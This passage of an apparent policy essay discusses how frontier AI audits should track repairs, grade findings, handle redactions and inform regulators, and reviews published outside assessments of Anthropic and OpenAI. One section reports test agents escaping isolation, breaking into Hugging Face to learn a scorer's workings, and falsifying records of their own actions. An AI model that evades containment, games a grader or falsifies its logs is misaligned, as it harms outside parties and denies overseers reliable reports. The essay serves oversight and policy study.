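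Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the act, and the office can sue a developer for the underlying breach but not for ignoring a recommendation. The higher penalty for repeat violations gives developers some reason to remove the cause of a problem. But for a company just over the revenue threshold, the $3 million maximum is about 0.6% of annual revenue, which may be less than the repair would cost.

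An Illinois auditor can make up for some of this by agreeing on a follow-up visit in the contract, perhaps 90 days after the report. The results would fit in a short letter, which the developer could voluntarily send to the state. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the audit duty begins. A trial that included the follow-up visit would show how long repairs take.

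### Five states for a recommendation

To follow a repair over several months, the auditor, the developer and the regulator need shared terms for its progress. The legal texts don't provide them. The five states below would be enough for most purposes, and the last column applies them to Developer A's block on unsigned releases.

| State | Meaning | Evidence needed | Developer A's block |
|---|---|---|---|
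| Open | the developer has the recommendation but no adequate plan | the recommendation and the date of receipt | received 1 June |
| Planned | the developer has committed to a specific change | a written plan with a responsible officer, resources and a date | the chief technology officer commits to 1 July |
| Implemented | the developer reports that the change is in place | a dated statement and the record of the change | the engineers' record of switching the block on |
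| Verified | someone independent of the repair has tested it, and it passed | test results, the version tested, the tester's name and an expiry date | 149 signed changes in a row, and the tool rejects unsigned test changes |
| Risk accepted | the developer has decided not to make the repair | a signed decision with reasons, the remaining risk, any compensating controls and a review date | the board explains why manual approval is enough |

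A recommendation's status should be able to move backwards. A "planned" recommendation returns to "open" if Developer A misses its date without agreeing a new one, and an "implemented" recommendation returns to "open" if the repair fails its test. A verified repair should lose that status when its expiry date passes or when the company rebuilds the system. The auditor should record the date of each change of status, because a recommendation that has been "planned" for 200 days needs more attention than one that became "planned" last week.

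"Risk accepted" is the state most open to abuse. A developer that accepts a risk of biological misuse accepts it mainly on behalf of other people, unlike a company that doesn't insure its own warehouse and bears most of the loss if it burns down. The board or a named executive should therefore make the decision, and the regulator should see it.

Accepting the risk also doesn't change the developer's legal position. Developer A would still be breaking its framework if it reopened the batch interface without a classifier, even if the board had carefully recorded its reasons. If an IVO has said that a corrective action is necessary to reach acceptable levels of mitigation, a developer that declines to take it remains below the standard, and the IVO should say so in its next report.

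### Why "implemented" is not "verified"

Incomplete testing is probably a bigger cause of false reports than dishonesty, though a developer has an obvious reason to report a repair as finished. Engineers usually test the path they have just repaired. At Developer A, they might test the main release path, forget the emergency one, and sincerely but wrongly report that the block is in place.

Small error rates add up over a long list. Suppose a developer reports that it has implemented 20 recommendations, and each report independently has a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.9^20, or about 12%, and on average two would be wrong. A board that saw "20 of 20 complete" couldn't tell which reports were wrong.

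The report should give the number of recommendations in each state, with the material weaknesses listed separately. If it gave only a single figure for closed recommendations, and 12 of the 20 were implemented, five verified and three risk accepted, a developer could describe all 20 as closed, although independent tests had confirmed only five.

Verifying every repair would be expensive, so it seems sensible to test all repairs of material weaknesses and a random sample of the others, and to leave the untested ones marked "implemented". The auditor could do the testing, or an internal team that had no part in the repair. For a material weakness an outsider is better, because the internal team reports to the same executives who want the matter closed.

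### What happens to recommendations elsewhere

GAO is a useful comparison because it can't compel an agency to follow its advice. It tracks its recommendations publicly and closes one as implemented only when its own staff are satisfied with the evidence. By its count, agencies have typically implemented about three-quarters of its recommendations within four years.

That is a good record for advice that carries no penalty if ignored, and it suggests that publicity and persistent checking can achieve a lot. But GAO also has the support of congressional committees, which can question an agency about its delays, and an AI auditor would lack that support. The four years are a bigger problem for AI, because a developer that releases a major model every 110 days would release about 13 in that time.

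The PCAOB uses the threat of publicity more directly. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, its criticisms of an audit firm's quality control stay private if the firm deals with them to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months of the inspection report. Otherwise, the PCAOB can publish them. The firm knows the deadline and the consequence from the start.

Under this arrangement, a company choosing an auditor can't see a serious criticism during those 12 months and may never learn of one that the firm fixed. Publication can also come late. In October 2011, about 29 months after Deloitte's year had run out, the PCAOB published criticisms of the firm from an inspection report dated May 2008.

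A year of secrecy would be far too long for an unfixed flaw that gives access to a dangerous model. It might suit governance fixes that take longer, such as making one officer responsible for classifier coverage.

Bank supervision provides a clear example of weak escalation. US examiners record problems as "matters requiring attention", which a bank's board has to address, and they can move to formal enforcement if it doesn't. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had started work in 2022 on a memorandum of understanding, a firmer agreement to fix the problems, but had not finished it when the bank collapsed.

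The supervisors had therefore found many of the bank's weaknesses, and their main failure was not making the bank fix them. But the count of 31 findings doesn't show which ones could bring down the bank, and such a long list may have made the urgent ones harder to see.

US bank regulators have since moved towards shorter lists. In October 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed limiting matters requiring attention mainly to practices that could be expected to cause material financial harm, and to violations of banking law. That autumn, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and to rely more on a bank's internal audit team, where that team is satisfactory, to confirm that the bank has fixed a problem.

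Supporters of these changes argue that procedural complaints distract examiners from the risks that cause banks to fail. AI regulators will face the same argument, especially if IVOs produce long lists of findings to protect their licences. A similar threshold would include Developer A's unscreened interface, but it might well exclude the three missing sign-offs because they looked like paperwork, even though they helped cause the gap. Relying on internal audit would also be premature, since most of the frameworks in the SaferAI review gave it no role.

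An auditor can avoid some of the kind of delay that occurred at Silicon Valley Bank by writing escalation dates into the report. For Developer A, the report could say that the IVO will tell the board within seven days if the block is not in place on 1 July, and will ask the Under Secretary to order an ad hoc assessment if it is still missing on 1 August. The interim restriction on new routes would stay in force throughout, so that the delay doesn't harm the public.

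## Giving regulators and the public a report they can use

A regulator who receives an audit report can ask for more information, order a new assessment, seek a penalty, restrict the model or take no action. Each decision depends on different facts, and the auditor will already have most of them.

| Decision | Facts the regulator needs |
|---|---|
| No action | the models and months covered; confirmation that no material weakness remains; who tested each repair, and when the result expires |
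| Request for information | the missing evidence, who holds it, when the auditor asked for it and what the developer replied |
| New assessment | the finding or repair in doubt, the configuration tested and what has changed since |
| Penalty | the exact commitment and framework version, the first and last day of the breach, the supporting records and any earlier violation |
| Emergency restriction | the model and route, whether the route is open now, who can use it and which repair would remove the danger |

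The auditor should put these facts on the first page. For the invented Developer A, the most important fact is that the batch interface closed on 2 May. An official can see from that date that the 61-day gap may justify a penalty but gives little reason for an emergency order. The official might otherwise spend the first days finding out whether the public is in danger.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so the auditor's grade could affect the amount. The maximum penalty triples after the first violation, so the auditor should also state in the report whether an earlier audit found a breach of the same commitment. Illinois officials can't order a new assessment or an emergency restriction under the act, so they most need the facts that help them set penalties.

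### Four forms of overall opinion

Financial auditors give their overall conclusion on a company's accounts in one of four standard forms. An unqualified opinion means the auditor found no serious problem. A qualified opinion means the accounts are sound except for a named matter. An adverse opinion means readers should not rely on the accounts. A disclaimer means the auditor lacked the evidence to reach a conclusion.

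An AI auditor could adopt these forms, although none of the Illinois, California or federal texts prescribes them. The auditor should give one opinion on the developer's compliance and, in an adequacy assessment, a separate opinion on each model. The triggers below are a proposal.

| Opinion | Compliance with the framework | Adequacy of a model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | no material deviation from any testable commitment | no material weakness at any time in the period |
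| Qualified | material deviations from a few named commitments, or missing evidence on a few | a material weakness that an independent tester has since confirmed as repaired, or missing evidence on one limited area |
| Adverse | deviations so numerous or central that the framework does not govern what the company does | a material weakness whose cause remains |
| Disclaimer | missing evidence that could reverse the whole conclusion | missing evidence that could reverse the whole conclusion |

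Financial auditors usually choose between a qualified and an adverse opinion by judging how much of the accounts a problem affects. That test would work badly here, because the small share of traffic on Developer A's open route is a poor measure of the danger. It is better to base the choice on whether the developer has removed the cause of the problem, which also gives the developer a reason to finish the repair.

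On 1 June, Developer A would receive an adverse opinion on Model A because its deployment tool still accepts unsigned changes. If the developer kept its other commitments, its compliance opinion would be qualified. If the repair to the tool passed its test in August, the auditor could also issue a qualified opinion on the model in December, naming the earlier weakness.

A developer might withhold records in the hope of getting a disclaimer instead of an adverse opinion. An auditor who has good evidence of an unrepaired material weakness should therefore give an adverse opinion, no matter how much other evidence is missing.

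### Why a single pass or fail misleads

A single verdict for the whole company would treat very different situations alike, though it would be easy to understand and hard for executives to hide. Suppose Developer A has closed its open route and expects to finish the repair in August, while another company has left its model weights poorly protected for a year and has no plan to fix the problem. Both would fail, although the second needs attention much sooner.

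A pass can be just as uninformative, because one auditor might give it after three weeks examining a single product and another after six months with access to everything.

Pass-or-fail verdicts also weaken a developer's incentive to fix problems. If a developer has two weaknesses that would each cause it to fail, it gains nothing from fixing only one. A developer near the pass mark has reason to put all its effort into disputing a single grade. Nearly all of the first EU platform audits ended in a negative overall opinion, which came close to creating this problem.

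The auditor should state next to each opinion how many material weaknesses were found, how many are still unfixed, how long the oldest of these has been open, and the level of access the opinion is based on.

### A findings register

A findings register is a machine-readable table with the same fields for every finding. A regulator could use it to list every overdue corrective action at every developer, or to see whether the same cause recurs from year to year. With ordinary reports, somebody would have to read hundreds of pages and copy out this information.

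For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 44 reports covering 116 audits of hiring algorithms in New York City. Their six-person team spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the reports. Most of the tables were not machine-readable, and some reports gave the dates of the data only in a footnote or not at all. The team combined the results into one table, with a row for each result and columns for the employer, auditor, year and other details.

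Frontier AI audits could have the same problem. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require machine-readable summaries in the transparency reports that developers publish with new models, but not in audit reports. The bill before the US House of Representatives would let the Under Secretary set formats for audit reports too, and a register would be a good use of that power.

The register below has one row for each corrective action. Each row includes a finding number so that software doesn't count a finding with four corrective actions as four findings. The sample row covers Developer A's block on unsigned releases, as it would stand on 1 June 2028. The last column shows which fields the public could see before the repair passes its test.

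| Field | Entry | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and action | A-2028-01, action 4 | shown |
| Model and version | Model A, 3.2 | shown |
| Route and users | batch interface; any paid account | shown |
| Risk | biological weapons | shown |
| Criterion | framework version 4, commitment 12 | shown |
| First and last day | 2028-03-03; 2028-05-02 | shown |
| Route open now | no | shown |
| Grade | material weakness | shown |
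| Confidence | condition high; cause moderate | shown |
| Misuse found | none; log review unfinished | shown |
| Cause | deployment tool accepts unsigned changes; no owner for route coverage | withheld |
| Action | block releases without a safety sign-off | "change to the release process" |
| Responsible officer | chief technology officer | shown |
| Due date | 2028-07-01 | shown |
| Test of completion | 149 signed changes in a row; tool rejects unsigned test changes | withheld |
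| State and date | open, 2028-06-01 | shown |
| Disputed by developer | grade | shown |

Most fields should take a value from a fixed list. If one auditor writes "material weakness" and another writes "high priority", software can't compare the two ratings. Causes and tests need free text, but each cause should also have a code, such as "no approval required" or "no responsible owner".

The number of findings is a poor way to rank developers, because a thorough auditor will find more problems than a careless one. Each report's entry in the register should therefore include the auditor's name, level of access and hours worked. The number of days from discovery to verified repair is probably a fairer measure, though a developer with harder repairs will still look slower.

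A complete register would also list the unrepaired weaknesses at every leading AI company, which would make it a valuable target for thieves. The FRONTIER Act calls for a secure method of submitting assessment reports. The regulator would need to protect the combined register at least as well as the developers protect their own copies.

### Who gets which version

Under all three kinds of audit in the table below, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website. The rules differ on what the developer may withhold and from whom. The Illinois column follows the enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly.

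| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | the same, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" | trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security, personal privacy |
| Limit on redaction | must be "necessary" | none stated | "only to the extent reasonably necessary" |
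| Explanation | nature and justification, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | nature and justification | nature and justification |
| Disputes | no procedure | no procedure | Under Secretary decides within 30 days |
| Main regulator receives | redacted report | unredacted copy of anything the developer redacts | report directly from the IVO |
| Attorney General receives | redacted report | redacted report | redacted report; full text on request |
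| Freedom-of-information requests | unredacted reports and auditors' papers are exempt | no specific exemption | reports, summaries and supporting materials are exempt |

Illinois gives officials the weakest access. Even when the Attorney General asks for the report, the developer may redact it on the same grounds as the public version. The Attorney General, who decides whether to seek a penalty, might therefore be unable to read the facts that would justify one. The act exempts "any unredacted version" in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain unredacted versions, but the audit provisions don't explain how.

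The Attorney General could sue a developer for failing to publish a compliant document, and might argue that excessive redaction makes a report non-compliant. But the office would have to make that argument before seeing the redacted text. A developer with nothing to hide could avoid the problem by voluntarily sending the office the full report, since the act would protect the report from public requests.

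For federal compliance audits, the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary a redacted report on request, but it also requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The second clause would make the first largely pointless for the Under Secretary, though not for the US Attorney General, who has no equivalent right to the full compliance report. The bill's freedom-of-information exemption covers only the section on IVO assessments. Only the general exemptions in federal law, such as the one for trade secrets, could protect an unredacted compliance report held by the government from disclosure.

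The bill is unclear about whether state attorneys general would receive full assessment reports. They could opt in to receive the reports, but another clause has the developer send them redacted copies. If a state obtained a full report, that state's public-records law might apply, because the federal exemption covers only material disclosed to the Under Secretary.

"Risk-prevention mechanisms" is a very broad ground for redaction, since an audit of safeguards is almost entirely about such mechanisms. A developer could cite it to hide the whole finding on Developer A's classifier. In assessments, the developer could redact only as much as is reasonably necessary, and officials could challenge any redaction beyond that. In its compliance report, it could cite the same ground with no stated limit and no procedure for a challenge.

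Only the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could start a redaction review. A researcher who suspected that a developer had hidden an embarrassing result would have to persuade one of them to act. If Developer A published its redacted report on 1 July and an official objected that day, the Under Secretary would have until 31 July to decide. Publishing an improperly redacted report would violate the disclosure rules and expose the developer to daily penalties, though the bill doesn't expressly require the developer to publish text that it wrongly hid.

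### Secrecy and public checking

Security is the best reason for redaction, because a working description of how to get past a safeguard can help an attacker. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason, because it benefits the company rather than the public. The most useful facts in a finding, such as its grade, its dates and the promise the company broke, are also rarely trade secrets.

Confidentiality may also make reports more candid. A developer's engineers may speak more freely if they don't expect to be quoted publicly, and an auditor can describe a weakness fully without worrying about who else will read about it.

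Publishing the report lets outsiders find mistakes that a regulator misses. Academic researchers might notice that an auditor's sample was too small or that a test used an outdated model. Customers can compare the report with their own experience. Publication also makes it harder for a regulator to ignore a serious finding or for a developer to quietly replace a strict auditor.

The developer is a poor choice to decide what the public sees, though both Illinois and the federal bill leave that decision to it. An auditor can limit the problem by writing the report in two parts, a main text that is safe to publish and a confidential annex with logs, bypass methods and test requests. The federal rules on assessments expressly allow such an annex. If the developer redacts the main text, readers can see that it removed something the auditor considered safe to publish.

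Each security redaction should also have an end date. Once a repair has passed its test, details of the weakness usually help an attacker much less, so the developer should publish them. Some details will stay dangerous, such as a way of phrasing requests that also works on other companies' models. Neither Illinois nor the federal bill requires developers to restore redacted text later, so the auditor would have to propose the date and the developer would have to agree to it.

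#### What to disclose before the repair

For Developer A, most of the finding is safe to publish because the batch interface is closed and attackers can no longer use it. The cause is more sensitive, because someone who knew that the deployment tool accepts unsigned changes might break into an engineer's account or watch for newly launched products. The public register can include the route and the dates but should withhold the cause until the block passes its test, probably in mid-August.

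If the interface were still open, the auditor would have to withhold much more. Even "one product lacks a biological-misuse filter" would encourage an attacker to try every product, and a company with eight products would give that attacker only eight to check. The public version could instead say:

"We found one material weakness in the safeguards against biological misuse of Model A, and it has not yet been repaired. We gave the board and the Under Secretary full details on 1 June. The repair is due on 1 July, and we will publish the full finding once the repair passes an independent test."

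Readers would learn how serious the weakness is, who knows about it and when to expect a repair, but not where it is. The statement would still help an attacker somewhat, by confirming that a search might succeed. If the weakness is so easy to find that disclosing its existence is dangerous, the developer should block the route of attack before publication. The 30 days allowed for publishing the report give it time to do so, and secrecy wouldn't protect the public from an attacker who found the weakness without help.

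### New York City's hiring-algorithm audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a law requires companies to publish audits but is vague about the details. The law took effect in July 2023 and covers software that scores or selects job applicants. Employers who use such software must have an independent auditor test it every year for racial and gender bias, and they must publish the results on their websites and notify applicants.

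For the study *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the 95% of employers with no public report broke the law. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for example by producing a score that counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether this applies to them. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. An employer with no public report might also not use such software, might not have found an auditor, or might have decided that hiding a completed audit was safer than publishing it. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance".

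Employers had reasons not to publish a report. The penalty for failing to comply was at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing one, while a published report could provide evidence for a far more expensive discrimination lawsuit. The law also set no limit on bias and gave no guidance on correcting a biased tool, so even a bad result did not trigger a repair.

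The published results looked good, perhaps because of this freedom. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 40% of women and 50% of men advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. US agencies generally suspect discrimination below that level. According to Gerchick and colleagues' account of the earlier research, 96% of the 386 ratios in 13 distinct reports were above 0.8. Selective publication alone could produce such a figure. Suppose 100 employers have good ratios and 100 have bad ones, and 20 employers with good ratios publish them but only one with bad ratios does. About 95% of the published reports would then look good.

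Gerchick and colleagues also found that many audits lacked demographic data on some applicants, and that accounting for those applicants could often put the tools below the 0.8 level. Their collection included audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city had no central public archive, and some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the team saved a copy.

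The New York State Comptroller later examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes. In the December 2025 audit, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurate its compliance reviews were, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the department had found one. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations.

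The 5% figure is a poor forecast for frontier AI. The New York law covers a huge number of employers, while the Illinois act covers a handful of large companies, identifies them by revenue and computing power, and has much higher penalties. Illinois will also publish a list of the large developers that have registered, as the federal government would under the FRONTIER Act. If a listed developer had no audit report on its website after the deadline, anyone could see that the report was missing.

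But some of New York's problems could recur. Frontier developers will also publish reports on their own websites, and neither Illinois nor the federal bill requires a public archive or requires developers to keep old redacted reports online. Developers must retain unredacted copies, but the public can't read those. Regulators could solve this cheaply by storing each public report on a government website, with its date and a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. Developers could also use discretion within a report, for example by deciding that an internal tool is not a separate model, but an auditor's list of excluded systems would reveal such decisions.

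### Whether regulators can read the reports

No regulator has yet handled a mandatory frontier AI audit report, so there is no record of how well one would do it. The Illinois act doesn't require the Attorney General or the state's emergency management agency to hire AI specialists, but its engrossed text does provide a source of money by having large developers share the cost of administering the act. If that cost were $3 million a year and ten developers shared it equally, each would pay $300,000, about the price of the most limited kind of audit.

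The FRONTIER Act creates the post of Under Secretary in a definition and doesn't set a budget, staffing level or any technical qualifications. The fees it would charge developers could pay only for the registration system, not for reviewing audits. In the first 180 days, the new office would have to write three sets of rules and set up two reporting systems. The bill provides for expert panels, but their stated job is to advise on IVO licences. GAO would report every year on whether there are enough IVOs, but it wouldn't have to assess whether the government has enough people to read the IVOs' work.

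The office would need roughly four or five full-time staff to read the findings and retest a tenth of them. If five very large developers each produced two assessment reports a year with 140 findings in each, the office would receive 1,400 findings a year. Reading them at two hours each would take 2,800 hours, or about one and a half full-time staff. Retesting a tenth of them at 40 hours each would take another 5,600 hours, or about three more people. This is a small team for a federal department. Recruiting the staff would probably be harder than funding the posts, because the same specialists can work for AI companies or for the IVOs.

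Without such specialists, officials could check that a report has every required part but not whether the evidence supports its findings. They might accept an auditor's claim that a classifier catches 95% of dangerous requests without noticing that the test requests came from the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the New York law as its main example, describes as unresolved the question of how auditors should communicate highly technical results.

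New York also shows that a regulator needs the power to look for problems as well as the ability to understand them. *Null Compliance* explains that the city's enforcement relied on complaints and the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own. Job applicants were unlikely to know that software had screened them unlawfully, and the researchers knew of no complaints when they published. The public is even less likely to notice an unscreened route to a frontier model. An AI regulator should therefore be able to choose some findings at random each year and obtain the underlying records without waiting for a complaint.

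## What published outside reviews of AI developers have reported

The Illinois act doesn't require any auditor to report on a developer before 2028, so the nearest evidence comes from outside reviews that developers have allowed voluntarily. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has done many of the most detailed reviews. Its *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and work at OpenAI. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first of those risk reports, describes itself as practice for obligations the company might later face under its own safety policy.

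METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews, though they give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It depends on donations, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. METR therefore has less to lose than a paid auditor if a company dislikes a finding. But a company can still decline to invite METR back, and METR would have little to review without access.

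Of the three main reviews below, one examines a company's argument, another examines an incident, and the third examines a company's internal data. None comes from the arrangement Anthropic announced in September 2026, under which outside evaluators will work inside the company.

### A review of the company's own argument

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. A model that could do research without people might speed up work on weapons or on more powerful AI. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, and reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. The model scored too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

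METR conducted its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) from 6 March to 27 April. METR saw the survey questions, summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with employees, an internal review, and some results from monitoring for faster AI progress. It listed each disagreement separately and graded it as minor, significant or critical.

Most of them concerned the survey. On the key question, employees had to say whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability they could choose was "under 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would give the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer other than "under 50%". Anthropic contacted all five to clarify, then reported that no participant believed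 the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so.

The survey would have been weak evidence even with better questions. If the 15 people who answered directly were a random sample, their agreement would be consistent with up to 18% of their colleagues disagreeing. METR also doubted that employees can judge AI's effect on their own work, based on its trials with software developers. Its broader objection was that the danger doesn't require full automation, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction.

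METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

The original review listed five significant issues, four minor ones and no critical ones. METR reserved "critical" for issues likely to change the report's main conclusion, and said it would probably have used that grade if it had lacked outside evidence and Anthropic had not supplied more. The grade therefore depends partly on whether the company's answer was right. A regulator would also want a grade for the procedure that produced the answer, since financial auditors grade a control by what it could miss. The same survey could have given a reassuring result for a dangerous model, so as a control it arguably had a material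 weakness, even though its answer about Opus 4.6 was correct.

METR published two versions of the review. One covered the report as it stood in April, and the other assumed that Anthropic would correct its statement about the survey and add a missing word. In a summary dated 8 May, METR (2026) recommended the first version to readers. Publishing both is a good way to address the problem of developers softening drafts, because anyone can see that the expected corrections removed one significant issue and one minor one. But in the second version, METR rated Anthropic's presentation of its evidence as sufficient before Anthropic had made the corrections. That treats planned corrections as verified, although METR promised another review if the final text differed in any way that mattered.

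The recommendations would be hard to enforce. METR asked for an answer option such as "under 1%", more neutral wording, a larger sample and the use of earlier signs of AI progress, such as spending on AI research. It set no deadlines and named no responsible officer. It also didn't say how large the sample should be, so a survey of 17 people would satisfy the request. METR could have used Anthropic's next risk report as the deadline, and asked a named executive to change the survey before then and to hand over the form and the anonymised answers.

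Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review, but it neither did so nor redacted anything. METR said that in future it wanted companies to have only the right to redact. Anthropic still had a veto over the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. This review of the company's August report was fairly light and based only on the internal version. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the reviewers questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

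A company's veto over a review matters even when the company doesn't use it, because readers can't tell how many other reviews it stopped. Anthropic reduced this problem in the spring by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way.

### An investigation of an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked rather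 than to steal answers. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. The investigators questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, and later pointed out that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back each time, and on the last visit gave them a fuller set of transcripts. In this case, pointing out a specific scope limitation led to better evidence.

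The three reviewers spent six days in all at OpenAI and worked from over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. To read every transcript in that time, each reviewer would have needed to finish about 72 a day, and the transcripts were extremely long. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. An auditor who does the same should report how many of the AI's readings a person checked and how many of those were wrong.

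The investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also disclosed that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They wrote that these concerns had affected some of their judgements in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. An auditor could easily leave such concerns out of a statutory report, because they don't look like an ordinary conflict of interest.

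OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase. They said they had noted any other redaction that was important to their conclusions.

A regulator would learn a lot from this report about what happened but would find little to enforce. OpenAI set the dates under investigation. Earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, and its planned repairs were all out of scope. The Decoder lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, including searches of the training data to see how often similar incidents occurred during training, which this investigation's scope did not allow.

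The report explains part of the cause. The makers of the hacking test had unintentionally included impossible tasks, and many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had been trying to solve one. OpenAI also let the agents share an internal system that was not designed to keep users apart. These are proximate causes, and an audit would also have to establish who at OpenAI was responsible for isolating the agents and whether anyone had tested the isolation.

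According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, the regulator most needs an independent opinion on the repairs, and this investigation could not provide one.

### An assessment from internal data

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the nonprofit METR's own estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's work, instead of a review of an argument that Anthropic had written. Anthropic invited METR and gave it internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, over about 11 weeks from mid-August to late October. METR also interviewed employees.

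METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on an internal index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR's criticisms of the earlier staff survey are a reason to give that estimate little weight.

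The doubling matters because Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. A compliance auditor would therefore need to know whether and when Anthropic crossed the threshold.

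In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

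In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold and that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and wrote that it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

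A numerical threshold is easier to audit than one that relies on words like "severe", but this case shows that a number isn't enough. With an estimate of 1.9 and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is close to even. The framework would also have to specify which measure counts, over what period, and whether the company must act when its central estimate reaches two or when it can no longer rule two out. Under the second rule, Anthropic would have had to act on its own private report.

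The August wording would also have been a hard case under the Illinois ban on materially misleading statements if the act had been in force. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of an estimate of 1.97, but few readers would have guessed that Anthropic's own estimate was so close to the threshold, or that the company thought it might already be over it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An auditor could quote both the public and private versions in a finding, note that Anthropic's central estimate supports the public wording, and leave a court to decide whether the difference was material.

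#### Redactions, replies and delay

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

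That is a good reason to keep the details from competitors but not from a regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would receive the full assessment report, but no law entitles an official to the private version of a voluntary report.

McCandlish otherwise agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He promised a report in the following weeks on how Anthropic is doing against the requirements of its own policy, along with new safety and security measures. Outsiders can check whether these appear, but he did not name the measures or give a date for each.

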